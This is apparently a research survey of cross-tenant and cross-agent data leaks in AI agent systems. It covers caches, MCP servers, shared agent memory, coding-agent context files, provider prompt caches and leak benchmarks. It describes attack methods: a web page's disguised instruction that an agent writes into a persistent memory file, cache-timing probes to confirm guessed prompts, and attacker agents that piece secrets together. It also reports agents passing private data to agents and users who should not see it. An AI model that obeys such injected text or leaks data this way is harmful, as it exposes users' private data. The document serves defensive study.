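Caches of model answers can fail in the same way without an attacker. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), an essay by a software engineer, gives the example of two tenants who both ask for a summary of their latest invoice. If the cache uses only the wording of the question as its key, the second tenant receives the first one's summary. At the clinic, Ben could receive Ana's answer if he asked "When is my next appointment?" after she did. The danger is greater in caches that also match similar questions, because Ana and Ben wouldn't have to use the same words. Adding the tenant to the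 key would separate the clinics, but separating Ana from Ben also requires adding the user.

### Asana's MCP server

Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that AI assistants could work with its customers' data. On 4 June it found that the server might have exposed one organisation's data to users in another. UpGuard (2025) quotes the company's notice to customers, which attributes the exposure to a bug in Asana's code, not an attack. The exposure was therefore a leak between tenants in normal use. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports Asana's estimate that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, and lists task details, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk.

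Asana took the server offline on the day it found the bug but didn't notify customers until 16 June. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), which reproduces the company's status page, shows that Asana called the interruption "maintenance" from 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June. The server was back the next day, but customers had to reconnect to it themselves.

The notice gives too little detail to assign the bug to one of the three groups. SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) attributes it to incomplete enforcement of access controls, which would suggest a missing identifier check. But that is a commentator's description, and a shared object or a coarse cache key could have produced the same result.

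Stopping the server also couldn't retrieve data it had already sent. Asana asked customers to check everything they had obtained through the server and delete what belonged to other organisations. Copies could also remain in assistants' summaries and memories.

### Exposures without a rate

These records show that the failures can occur in software people use, but not how common they are. The TypeScript advisory doesn't report how many servers shared a transport or how many responses were misdirected. For the Python flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) lists exploitation as "none" in an assessment dated 16 July 2026. This means the assessors knew of no attacks, though some may have occurred.

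The two companies' figures describe possible exposure. OpenAI believed that the number of users whose data actually reached someone else was "extremely low" but didn't publish it. According to UpGuard, there was no indication that other users had viewed the data exposed by Asana's bug. Calculating a leak rate would require the number of leaks and the number of requests in which a leak could have happened, and neither company's account provides them.

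Published reports also skew toward open-source libraries, because outsiders can inspect the code and report its faults. A company that runs a private service may be the only one able to find a leak in it, and may decide not to publish what it finds. Some leaks are never noticed. According to tianpan.co, monitoring software records a reply containing another tenant's document as a success, because the server returned a valid answer. The recipient may not notice either, especially if the model used the document without quoting it.

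The essay suggests a test for such leaks. A tester stores a long random value as one tenant, then logs in as another and searches every reply, cache and log for it. Both accounts have to be active at the same time, since many of these faults appear only when requests overlap. The search would miss a document that affected an answer if the random value didn't appear in that answer, so the tester also has to record the owner of every document the system retrieves.

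## Tests of running services and agent products

Researchers who probe a running service can calculate the leak rates missing from advisories and incident reports, because they choose the requests and know how many the service should have refused. These rates apply only to the requests they tested, which they often design to provoke a leak.

### A shared memory with nested scopes

MemClaw is a commercial service where a customer's agents store facts and retrieve them by search or by identifier. Its scopes are nested. An item in agent scope is only for the agent that wrote it, so agent scope is a form of component scope. Fleet scope covers a group of agents, and tenant scope covers all of one customer's fleets. The clinic could put its booking and billing agents in a front-desk fleet and its records agent in a medical fleet.

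Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, set a condition for correct retrieval. If agent a makes a request and gets back a set of items r, then for every item w with scope s:

w ∈ r ⇒ auth(a, s, G)

Here auth(a, s, G) means that the service's rules, G, allow agent a to see an item with scope s. The check has to cover the full scope, so the booking agent can't see a medical item just because both belong to the same clinic. A service that returned nothing would also meet the condition, so the researchers counted wrongly withheld items too.

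The test on 30 May 2026 used four fleets of six agents within one tenant. One agent in each fleet stored two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself alone. Each of the 24 agents then tried to obtain all eight secrets, for a total of 192 attempts. Six agents were allowed to read each fleet secret and one was allowed to read each private secret, so 28 attempts should have succeeded and 164 should have failed.

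In the search test, each query repeated a secret's wording and asked for results from the searching agent's own fleet. MemClaw returned 72 of the 164 items it should have withheld and missed 4 of the 28 it should have returned. In 20 of the 164 cases, the searcher was one of the five fleet mates of a private secret's owner, and a fleet filter can't hide the secret from them. So at least 52 of the 72 leaks must have crossed from one fleet to another.

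The researchers received all 164 items when they fetched them by identifier. This isn't in itself a violation, because they used a key for the whole tenant, which opens everything the customer has stored. They had assigned each request to an agent for scoring, but the key carried no agent's identity for MemClaw to check. The search requests used the same kind of key, so the 72 leaks show that the fleet filter failed, not that an agent got past limits on its own key.

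To test those limits, Margalit and colleagues created keys for individual agents with different trust levels. Under MemClaw's documented rules, an agent at level 1 may write in its own fleet but needs level 2 to read another fleet's items. A single request exposed a gap that the documented rules did not reveal, when a level 1 agent fetched another fleet's item. MemClaw had identified the agent correctly, but the code that handled the fetch compared only the tenants and did not check the agent's fleet, its trust level or the item's scope. At the clinic, a booking agent that found the identifier of Ana's prescription in a log could have used it to fetch the prescription.

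The operator fixed the gap the next day. In a larger test of fetching, level 1 agents tried to read other fleets' items 36 times and never succeeded. Level 2 agents succeeded in all 36 of their attempts, as they should have. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate reaches 9.6%. But ordinary code should treat identical requests identically, so the greater uncertainty is about routes the researchers didn't retest, including search.

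A separate test of how facts spread was more reassuring. An agent stored 40 facts for its fleet, and three fleet mates and two outsiders from the same tenant searched for each one. The fleet mates found the fact in 117 of 120 searches, and the outsiders in 0 of 80. This is hard to reconcile with the 72 leaks, because both tests searched for items by their own wording. The researchers attribute the fleet mates' three misses to similar facts that ranked higher, but ranking probably doesn't explain why the outsiders found nothing. Until someone repeats both tests, it is safer to assume that the search filter can fail.

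Three of the study's five authors work for Caura.ai, the company behind MemClaw. They published results that reflect badly on their own product, along with logs of the tests, which makes the study more credible. But outsiders can no longer reproduce the original fetching gap. The study also used only one tenant, so it can't show whether one customer could read another's memory.

### Text that outlives its session

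A coding agent usually runs on one programmer's computer, where there may be no other user to leak data to. The greater danger is that untrusted text from one task contaminates later ones. In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) looked for such contamination in 12 agent harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can find and install its own extensions.

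They describe each source of context by three properties:

- Its content is the text that the harness puts into the context.
- Its role is the priority of that text when instructions conflict. System messages rank highest and tool results usually rank lowest.
- Its scope is user, project or session. The harness loads a user-scoped source in all of that person's projects, a project-scoped source in one project, and a session-scoped source only while the agent is running.

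User and session scope mean much the same here as in the clinic example. Project scope lies between them and suits programming, where instructions for one codebase should last for months without affecting another.

An escalation across scopes occurs when text under an attacker's control moves from a source with a narrower scope to one with a wider scope. Suppose the clinic's programmer asks a coding agent to read a web page about a payment library:

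1. The page enters the context as a tool result, with low priority and session scope.
2. The page contains an instruction disguised as advice worth remembering. The model follows it, and the agent writes the text to a memory file.
3. The programmer closes the session, and the page disappears from the context.
4. The harness loads the memory file when the agent next starts. If the file has user scope, the text is now in the context even when the programmer is working on the records database.

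The agent is allowed to write to its own memory, so a file permission check wouldn't stop this. The text may also gain priority, because many harnesses give memory files a higher role than tool results. They assign the role based on where the text is stored, not where it came from.

Li and colleagues built a tool to find such sources. It uses a language model to read a harness's code and list everything that can enter the context. Ordinary code then checks the list by planting a random marker in each source and looking for it in the requests sent to the model. This code starts the agent twice in one project and once in another to determine each source's scope. The tool listed 463 sources and confirmed 282. It excluded 161 because an attacker couldn't freely control their content, and it couldn't confirm the other 20.

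Of the 282 confirmed sources, 181 had project scope, 74 had user scope and 27 had session scope, so about nine in ten could outlast the session. The harnesses gave 183 of them the highest priority. Some were memory files that users might know about, but others were settings, folder listings or records of recent code changes. Vendors often don't document these, and different vendors treat similar sources differently. Project instructions, for example, have user priority in Codex and Claude Code but system priority in several other harnesses. The researchers want vendors to publish a list of every source with its role and scope.

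The researchers describe all 282 sources as vulnerable. Finding a marker in a request proves that text in that source reaches the model, but not that an attacker can get text into the source. They tested this second step on 1,761 pairs of sources in which text moving from the lower source to the higher one would gain priority, a wider scope or both. The scope would widen in 821 of these pairs. They put a harmless instruction in the lower source, ran the agent, deleted the original instruction and restarted the agent with an unrelated task. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the instruction reached the higher source in 1,315 pairs and changed the agent's behaviour in 1,034. These two totals don't separate gains in scope from gains in priority.

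These numbers don't predict how often an attack would succeed in practice. The researchers put the instruction where the agent would read it, which a real attacker would first have to manage. But they used simple, standard wording, and a skilled attacker could probably do better.

Asking the user for approval can interrupt the process. When the researchers ran the harnesses in a mode that lets agents act largely without approval, 10 of the 12 could still change their own configuration files, while the other two, Claude Code and Aider, asked first. The researchers reported their findings to the vendors or maintainers of all 12. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and the developers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline released new versions to reduce the risk.

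### Prompt caches shared between customers

Model providers also keep state that their customers never see. An agent sends much of the same text with every call, so providers save the model's intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt in a key-value (KV) cache and reuse them when a later prompt starts with exactly the same tokens. Unlike the answer caches in the invoice example, a KV cache doesn't give one customer another's answer. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* states that the response is the same with or without caching.

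The response does start sooner, however. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, ran a small model on vLLM, a common program for serving models, and found that the first token of a cached prompt arrived in 22% of the usual time. If two customers share a cache, one can use this difference to test a guess about the other's prompts. Suppose someone has obtained what may be the clinic's confidential instructions to its agents. If they send the text to the same provider, an unusually fast response suggests that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. The test doesn't identify that customer, but it suggests that the instructions are genuine and in use.

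Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They used one account to send a prompt of random letters, then used another to send a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the response time. They compared 250 of these response times with 250 for entirely new prompts. Because the letters were random, it was practically impossible that an unrelated customer had sent the same text.

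Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for an embedding model. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's chat model shared caches only within an organisation, as the companies' documentation stated. After Gu and colleagues reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation.

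Failing to detect caching was weaker evidence than detecting it. DeepSeek's response times showed no sign of caching, even though its responses reported how many tokens came from a cache. Those counts confirmed that DeepSeek kept users' caches separate, which response times alone couldn't have shown.

Reconstructing an unknown prompt is much harder than confirming a guess, and Gu and colleagues couldn't make reconstruction practical. An attacker would have to guess the prompt token by token, and one wrong token would end the match. Each guess also enters the cache, so a fast response to a second attempt may reveal only the attacker's own earlier request.

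Providers now set clearer boundaries for prompt caches. OpenAI promises not to share them between organisations. Anthropic does the same and, on its own service, also separates the workspaces within an organisation. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, Anthropic separates only organisations. These boundaries don't automatically protect the clinics in the example. The provider treats the company that runs their assistant as one organisation, so all its clinics could share a cache.

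Gateways such as LiteLLM can have the same problem. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested the gateway OpenRouter in November and December 2025. Fahey found no sharing of cached text between accounts when calling OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly, but found it with all three through OpenRouter. At Groq, every request that should have been able to use the other account's cached text did so, compared with 4.8% at OpenAI. Fireworks didn't report cached tokens, so Fahey detected the sharing from its response times.

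OpenRouter was using its own credentials for all these customers, so they looked like a single organisation to each provider. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider keys. The leak arose only when the two services worked together, so it could exist even if the providers' documentation was accurate. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code, but didn't respond when invited to view it.

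Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, found the same weakness more widely. They relied on the number of cached tokens that providers report with each response, not on timing. Their basic test has four requests:

| Request | Purpose | Cached tokens if customers share | Cached tokens if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A sends a new text | Fill the cache | 0 | 0 |
| Customer B sends the same text | Test for sharing | 1,408 | 0 |
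| Customer A sends it again | Confirm that caching works | 1,408 | 1,408 |
| Customer B sends an unrelated text | Rule out a false signal | 0 | 0 |

Five open-source gateways showed the sharing pattern with both OpenAI and Anthropic when the two customers' requests used one provider credential. None gave each customer a separate credential by default. On OpenRouter, Sun and colleagues found sharing for 12 of 28 popular models. They found no sharing on the route they tested for one model, got inconclusive results for 11 and didn't test four. Twelve is therefore a minimum for these 28 models, and it is little help in estimating what fraction of ordinary requests is exposed.

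On one route, the researchers also recovered an unknown text of eight words, each chosen from four options they already knew (65,536 possible sequences). They got every word right with 258 requests, including controls. With 2,048 options per word, the same method would need 98,370 requests. The researchers found no stable way to recover arbitrary text from a real service.

A separate cache for every customer would stop the sharing, but *Mirage* (2026) points out that the provider would lose the savings from prompt beginnings that many customers have in common. Gu and colleagues expected this loss to be small because different users rarely send the same long beginning. This is much less true of agents, whose standing instructions and tool descriptions can run to thousands of tokens. In a calculation based on recorded conversations and real agents' instructions, Sun and colleagues found that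 complete separation would cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as sharing everything. Sharing only approved public text, and separating customers from the first private token onwards, would add only 1.7% to 2.5% to the cost of sharing everything. Addagada estimates from a simulation that a similar split would keep 93% of the benefit of caching. With such a split, the clinics could share general instructions but nothing from Ana's file.

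### How quickly the findings date

A test covers one version of a service on one date. Fireworks shared its cache among all customers in autumn 2024, but a year later Fahey found that it kept each account's cache separate when customers called it directly. That separation didn't extend to customers who reached Fireworks through OpenRouter.

The available protections can change within months. OpenAI lets developers attach a `prompt_cache_key` to a request. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues classed it as a routing aid with no security guarantee, although separate keys did stop the cache sharing in their small trial. By November, OpenAI was advising developers to use a different key for each customer, partly to "help prevent cache-hit probing across users". A company serving several clinics therefore has a reason to use a separate key for each one, but OpenAI's advice doesn't guarantee that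 this will prevent probing.

The test methods stay useful longer than the results. Margalit and colleagues, Gu and colleagues, and Fahey all published their test code, so operators can run the same checks after each update or whenever they add a gateway.

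## Experiments on leaks between agents in one system

Outsiders who test a running service can rarely see what its agents send each other. In a controlled experiment, researchers build the system, plant the private data and record every message. They can then check whether data that one agent needs also reaches agents that don't need it.

### Scenarios and channels

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, wrote 1,000 test scenarios, 250 each for healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Besides the available tools and the expected results, each scenario has five parts:

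- The task is a request in ordinary language, such as scheduling a follow-up appointment.
- The private vault lists the sensitive data, with a median of 29 fields.
- The allowed fields are the few that the task requires, with a median of three. Two specialists rated every field, and a field entered this list only if both thought the task probably or definitely required it.
- The agent arrangement says whether one agent or several do the work.
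- The attack level is "none" in half the scenarios. The rest contain a weak attack, such as instructions on a malicious web page, or a strong one, such as a compromised tool.

El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish seven channels through which data can leak, but tested only three of them in every run.

| Channel | Example at the clinic | Extent of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | The reply to Ana | All runs |
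| Messages between agents | The booking agent's request to the billing agent | All runs |
| Shared memory | Notes that both agents can read | All runs |
| Tool inputs | Values sent to an insurer's website | 100 scenarios per model |
| Logs | The record of the agents' steps | 100 scenarios per model |
| Tool outputs | The insurer's answer | Demonstration only |
| Files | A saved invoice | Demonstration only |

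Ordinary code first checks a channel for exact copies of vault fields and recognisable formats such as card numbers. A language model then scores how closely the channel's content matches the meaning of each field. The channel leaks if the score is above 0.72 for any vault field that is not in the allowed set.

### One run at the clinic

Suppose there is no attacker, and the task is to book Ana a follow-up for Friday and check that her insurance covers it. The allowed fields are her name, her insurance number and the appointment date. The rest of her file, including her prescription, is in the vault.

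1. The booking agent asks the billing agent to check the insurance and pastes in a summary of Ana's file, which mentions the antidepressant.
2. The billing agent checks the policy and saves the summary to shared memory.
3. The booking agent tells Ana that her appointment is on Friday and her insurance covers it.

An auditor who reads only the reply will find nothing wrong, even though the message and the shared memory have both leaked the prescription. El Yagoubi and colleagues report this pattern in real healthcare workflows, where a scheduling agent sent another agent the patient's complete medical record and then returned a confirmation that revealed none of it.

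### Leakage by channel

The researchers ran the scenarios on five models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini. They obtained 4,979 usable records, each covering one scenario run both with one agent and with two.

| Channel | Leaked with one agent | Leaked with two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Not applicable | 68.8% |
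| Shared memory | Not applicable | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Adding an agent reduced leakage in the final output but increased total leakage. The reduction may have come from the prompts, because the coordinating agent received a more structured task than the single agent did. The increase is partly a result of the experiment's design, since a single agent has no other agent to message and the comparison leaves out its tool inputs and logs.

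In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, privileged data leaked through a message or the shared memory but not through the output. An output audit would have missed these runs, which make up about 60% of the runs that leaked anywhere. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as the share of violations that an output audit would miss, but it is a share of all runs. Output filters can also miss internal leaks. In a smaller set of scenarios, one filter cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%.

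All five models leaked more in messages than in final answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least, with 28.1% in messages and 3.3% in answers, and Mistral Large leaked most, with 96.2% and 47.5%. Counting leaks in shared memory did not raise the total, because every run that leaked there also leaked in a message or the answer, though a copy in memory may last longer.

Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack, 70.6% with a weak attack and 66.3% with a strong one, so attacks made little difference. In a separate test without attacks, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs on four frameworks (LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGPT and MetaGPT). The researchers attribute the higher rate in the main experiment to its attacks, but the rate was about as high in its runs without attacks. A different selection of scenarios is a more likely reason.

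### More agents and other frameworks

AgentLeak tested only pairs of agents. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, reused 485 of its scenarios with up to ten agents and tracked one forbidden value in each scenario. With no attacker, the value reached at least one of the added agents in 35.3% of scenarios when seven agents worked in a star around a coordinator. The rate was 44% to 46% when all agents could write to each other and 49.9% in a hierarchy of seven.

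The share of scenarios with a leak in any channel stayed at about 61% to 63% in every arrangement. Extra agents therefore changed who received the data more than whether it leaked. But Ogundoyin and Ikram classed every added agent as unauthorised, so we can't tell from their results how a team would behave if some of the new agents had a reason to see the data.

Those figures are for Qwen3-32B. In the same larger arrangements, the rate was 57% to 66% for GPT-5 mini and 9% to 12% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Despite its low average, Gemini leaked some types of data much more often than others. In the hierarchy, it rarely forwarded structured data such as dates of birth and account numbers, but internal notes reached an added agent in 36.4% of cases and criminal histories in 63.6%. At the clinic, a model like this might withhold Ana's insurance number but pass on her doctor's remarks.

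The leak rate also depended on the framework. With the same model and scenarios, it was 43.4% for AutoGen and between 21% and 26% for LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI. Semantic Kernel, LlamaIndex, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Google's ADK were all below 0.7%, too close together to rank. ADK's documentation shows that other agents' code can read every key in its state, so its low rate doesn't mean that the state is closed to them. In this test, a value leaks only if something copies it into a recorded channel.

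A comparison of LangGraph and AutoGen suggests how shared state spreads data. In AutoGen's hierarchy, the value reached an added agent in 34.0% of runs when at least one added agent was one step from the agent that first had it, but in only 2.8% when all were further away. A value passed by message spreads further only if each agent along the way repeats it. In LangGraph, where the value can stay in the shared state, the rates were 55.9% and 60.3%. Ogundoyin and Ikram caution that other differences between the frameworks, such as scheduling, may have contributed.

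In conversations that followed scripted types of turn, when one agent asked another to confirm or restate a value, the turn disclosed it 26% of the time. No other type of turn, including handovers between agents, had a disclosure rate above 3%.

### Harmless pieces that reveal a secret together

A secret can also leak when no single message contains it. Suppose the booking agent will disclose that patient 2087 sees Dr Weiss, the billing agent that patient 2087 is Ana, and the records agent that Dr Weiss treats only depression. Anyone who gets all three answers can work out Ana's diagnosis, though each answer looks harmless alone. Lahjouji and Colaco call this "composition" and reserve "inference" for secrets deducible from a single response.

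In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested whether an agent could infer a secret by combining other agents' answers. In each of 119 invented scenarios, they gave each "defender" agent a different table, such as one linking customer numbers to names and another linking the numbers to purchases. No table contained the secret, but it could be inferred by combining the defenders' answers with what the attacking agent already knew. The attacker, running on Qwen3-32B, questioned the defenders one at a time. Other questions required the same kind of inference but led to a harmless fact, so the defenders were supposed to answer them.

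The attacker received a correct plan of what to ask, so the results approximate an upper limit on leakage, not the success rate of someone who has to find the plan. Patil and colleagues compared six defences:

- The defender reasons step by step before answering.
- It also receives a list of sensitive combinations.
- It also sees the earlier questions.
- It also estimates what the questioner already knows and could work out.
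- One defender votes several times on whether to answer, and a single vote against blocks the answer.
- All the defenders share their histories of questions and answers and vote, and again one objection is enough.

The table gives the percentage of harmful combinations blocked, followed by the percentage of harmless ones that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
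| Reasoning alone | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| With sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| With earlier questions too | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Estimating the questioner's knowledge | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Repeated votes by one defender | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Joint vote | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

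With reasoning alone, Qwen3-32B allowed 68.9% of the harmful combinations and the same share of the harmless ones, so it didn't distinguish between them, and neither did Gemini. The last three defences blocked far more harmful combinations, but some also blocked many legitimate questions. The best result, Gemini with a joint vote, handled both the harmful and the harmless question correctly in only 61.8% of pairs.

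The joint vote also creates a risk that these scores don't measure. The defenders pool the answers they have given, so each one gains access to the pieces the attacker has collected. A successful attack on any one defender could then expose all of those pieces.

Newer evidence suggests that accidental combinations are much rarer. Ogundoyin and Ikram checked 172,949 pairs of agents for a secret that neither agent had but the two together revealed. A model flagged 503 pairs, and a manual check rejected all of them. This doesn't contradict Patil and colleagues, who deliberately split each secret across the tables and gave the attacker a plan for joining the pieces. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for secrets that came together during ordinary work, and only between two agents.

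*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studies an outsider who sees only a research agent's web searches. In one example, three searches together reveal that a retailer's online traffic grew by 15%. When the research agent ran on the small model Qwen3-4B, a model that read its searches recovered private company information in 34.0% of tasks. That figure counts leaks from single searches as well as leaks from several searches combined.

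Answers can also reveal private data that no agent has stated. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures this leakage as mutual information, which is how much an agent's output reduces uncertainty about its private data. If the clinic gives forty-minute appointments mainly to patients on antidepressants, the booking agent can infer from the records agent's answer, "forty minutes", that Ana is more likely to have been prescribed one. Such clues can accumulate as each agent passes its output to the next.

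### Does an internal copy count as a leak?

In the example run, no person outside the clinic's system saw Ana's prescription, but El Yagoubi and colleagues still count the run as a leak. They distinguish three levels of seriousness. The first is a policy violation, in which an agent shares more than the task requires. The second is the higher risk of later exposure that the extra copy creates. The third is a breach, which occurs only when the data reaches someone who shouldn't have it. They measure policy violations and don't claim that each one is a breach.

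They count internal copies partly because of where those copies can go next. Harnesses often log messages, and staff or suppliers may be able to read the logs. In the tests of 100 scenarios per model, agents sent private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, and leaks through the logs were even more common. An attacker who takes over the billing agent can steal Ana's prescription from it only if that agent has a copy. Privacy law may matter even without an attack, because European and American health-data rules limit internal use to what is necessary.

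However, the company that runs the agents already holds the data, and it can restrict the logs and delete the copies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this arrangement, in which one organisation controls every agent, "singular governance". *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) scores only actions that change the agent's environment or communicate with outside parties, so as not to penalise internal reasoning that never reaches a recipient. AgentLeak's comparison is also awkward because a single agent can have Ana's whole file in its context without penalty, but if two agents share the work, a message containing the same file counts as a leak.

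The strongest reason to count an internal copy as a leak is that the receiving agent can expose data in ways the sender can't. If both agents use the same tools and logs, a second copy of the prescription adds little risk. If the billing agent sends invoices to an outside company or reads e-mail from strangers, the prescription could leave the system through that agent. AgentLeak's main results can't separate these cases, because they record only whether each channel leaked, not which field. *PiSAs* (2026) scores leaks more precisely by marking both whether an item suits the task and which users may see it.

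Much of the sharing also seems unnecessary, though the agents needed some private data from each other. In 120 scenarios, El Yagoubi and colleagues used a filter to remove forbidden fields from messages and memory. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task success fell only from 78.6% to 73.9%. Blocking all sensitive data between agents reduced task success much more, to between 35% and 65% in another 50 scenarios.

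### Invented files and model judges

Because the files are invented, researchers know every secret in advance and can repeat a task with one thing changed. This makes their comparisons between channels or arrangements more reliable than their percentages, which don't apply to a real clinic. AgentLeak, for example, gave the agents access to about ten private fields for every one the task required. A harness that fetched only the required fields would have much less to leak.

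The rates can also depend on which fields count as allowed. The formula in El Yagoubi and colleagues' paper exempts allowed fields, but a table of definitions in the same paper treats all vault data as forbidden between agents. Under that stricter rule, even Ana's name in the message to the billing agent would be a leak.

Leak rates also depend on what is counted. AgentLeak scores a whole run as leaking if one forbidden field appears. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) instead measured the share of a person's forbidden details that came out in a conversation between two agents, which averaged about 1% to 5% depending on the model. These rates are much lower than AgentLeak's, but if 100 details are forbidden, 5% means five disclosures in one conversation.

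Most of this scoring depends on language models, because agents often paraphrase. Of the 226 leaks that AgentLeak breaks down by detection method, 184 required a model to detect them. On 1,000 test passages, the judge model wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages and missed 7.4% of leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because of the missed leaks, but false alarms push the rates up. If the judge scored ten harmless messages separately and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one 39% of the time. An expert who reviewed 100 reported leaks agreed with 94, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the result.

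A judge that works on one set of texts may also need adjusting for another. Ogundoyin and Ikram found AgentLeak's threshold of 0.72 less accurate on their sample and lowered it to 0.50. Gurung and colleagues scored the same 100 tasks twice, using a different model as attacker and judge each time. The measured leak rate for one research agent rose from 38.3% to 52.0%, but the three agents they compared ranked the same both times.

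## Experiments on leaks between users and between sessions

Each AgentLeak run served one user, so a leak meant that the user's data had spread too far among their own agents. Agents that serve several users can also leak one user's data to another. If agents store data between sessions, something a user said in March can appear in a May message to someone they never meant to tell.

### Several users and one task

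*PiSAs*, a set of tests from July 2026 that was revised in October, tests agents on tasks that require data from several users. The revised version has 265 scenarios in nine families, including one about assigning IT tickets to staff. Each item has one label for the task and one for the audience, and the two can conflict.

Suppose the clinic's staff use a shared assistant to plan Saturday's shifts within a budget. Dr Weiss tells it, "I can't do Saturday, I have physiotherapy." The assistant needs Dr Weiss's availability but not the reason for it, so the physiotherapy is inappropriate for the task. Everyone's hourly pay is appropriate because the assistant needs it to calculate the cost of the shifts, but only the manager may see it. If the assistant tells another doctor what Dr Weiss earns, it gives the wrong person information that it needed for the task.

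The researchers compared three arrangements. In one, all users share a single agent that starts with everybody's data. In the other two, several agents have to request data from each other, in a centralised or a decentralised network. The table covers agents without memory, under the strictest privacy instruction the researchers tried. Each cell gives the percentage of inappropriate items that the agents shared, followed by the percentage of tasks they completed correctly.

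| Model | One shared agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5 / 61.5 | 57.9 / 47.0 | 47.5 / 39.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5 / 78.5 | 35.3 / 54.1 | 19.7 / 57.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.0 / 65.6 | 32.7 / 40.0 | 24.8 / 47.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 43.0 / 65.6 | 22.6 / 45.2 | 17.3 / 51.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.1 / 70.4 | 12.5 / 54.1 | 10.4 / 58.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3 / 83.3 | 18.1 / 71.2 | 11.4 / 71.1 |
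| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8 / 73.7 | 16.1 / 45.9 | 9.2 / 59.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3 / 76.3 | 15.6 / 33.7 | 11.9 / 41.9 |

Splitting the data among agents reduced inappropriate sharing for every model except Kimi K2.5, which shared more in the centralised network. But every model also completed fewer tasks, because an agent that has to ask for information may not ask for everything it needs.

Agents also passed on items that the recipient's user wasn't allowed to see. Depending on the model, they disclosed 10.8% to 25.0% of such items in the centralised network and 10.2% to 33.6% in the decentralised one. *PiSAs* sets this rate at 100% for a single shared agent because all users talk to the same agent, so that figure describes what the agent can access rather than what it disclosed.

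These rates are higher because the researchers ran each scenario three times and counted an item as leaked if it came out in any run. They also counted a run as failed if it leaked an inappropriate item, exposed a hidden one or missed a required one. Even the best combination, GPT-6 Astra in the decentralised network, failed in 79.6% of runs.

When the researchers added a private memory for each user and a shared memory to the decentralised network with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the required information. They sent fewer messages because they could read the memory instead, and under the strictest instruction the share of inappropriate items in their messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4%. An audit of messages alone would therefore have recorded an improvement, even though the share of hidden items that reached the wrong user's agents rose from between 15%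 and 28%, depending on the instruction, to between 36% and 50%.

The researchers conclude that the models' judgement is the bottleneck. Working as a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol shared only 0.2% of personal details unrelated to the task. It shared 35.7% of private details attached to something the task required, such as Dr Weiss's physiotherapy, and 42.9% of items that looked relevant but weren't. Giving the model a cleaned version of each required item and a note on what was private reduced the leaks substantially. But someone then has to decide in advance what is private, which is the judgement the model was supposed to make.

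Filters on the agent's output had a similar tradeoff. Two of them reduced inappropriate sharing by GPT-5.6 Sol from 24.8% to about 6%, but the share of required information it gathered fell from 97.0% to between 75% and 78%. A small model with special privacy training did worse than the general models on both measures.

This is good evidence that models are poor judges of what a task requires. It is weaker evidence about limits on who may see an item, because the main tests relied on an instruction in the prompt to enforce them. Ordinary code with a list of who may see Dr Weiss's pay could withhold it from other doctors without any judgement by a model. *PiSAs* also leaves out attackers and users with conflicting aims, and each test covers a single task.

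### Retrieval from a pooled memory

Dr Weiss and the manager at least have a task in common. Ana and Ben don't, so nothing in her file should ever help to answer him. In *MemLeak* (2026), Mudgal and colleagues traced leaks between such users to a memory search that covers everyone's entries at once. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, describe three fixes from its experiments with invented users, each of which can block this path:

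- The harness can keep a separate store for each user. A search on Ben's behalf then never touches Ana's entries.
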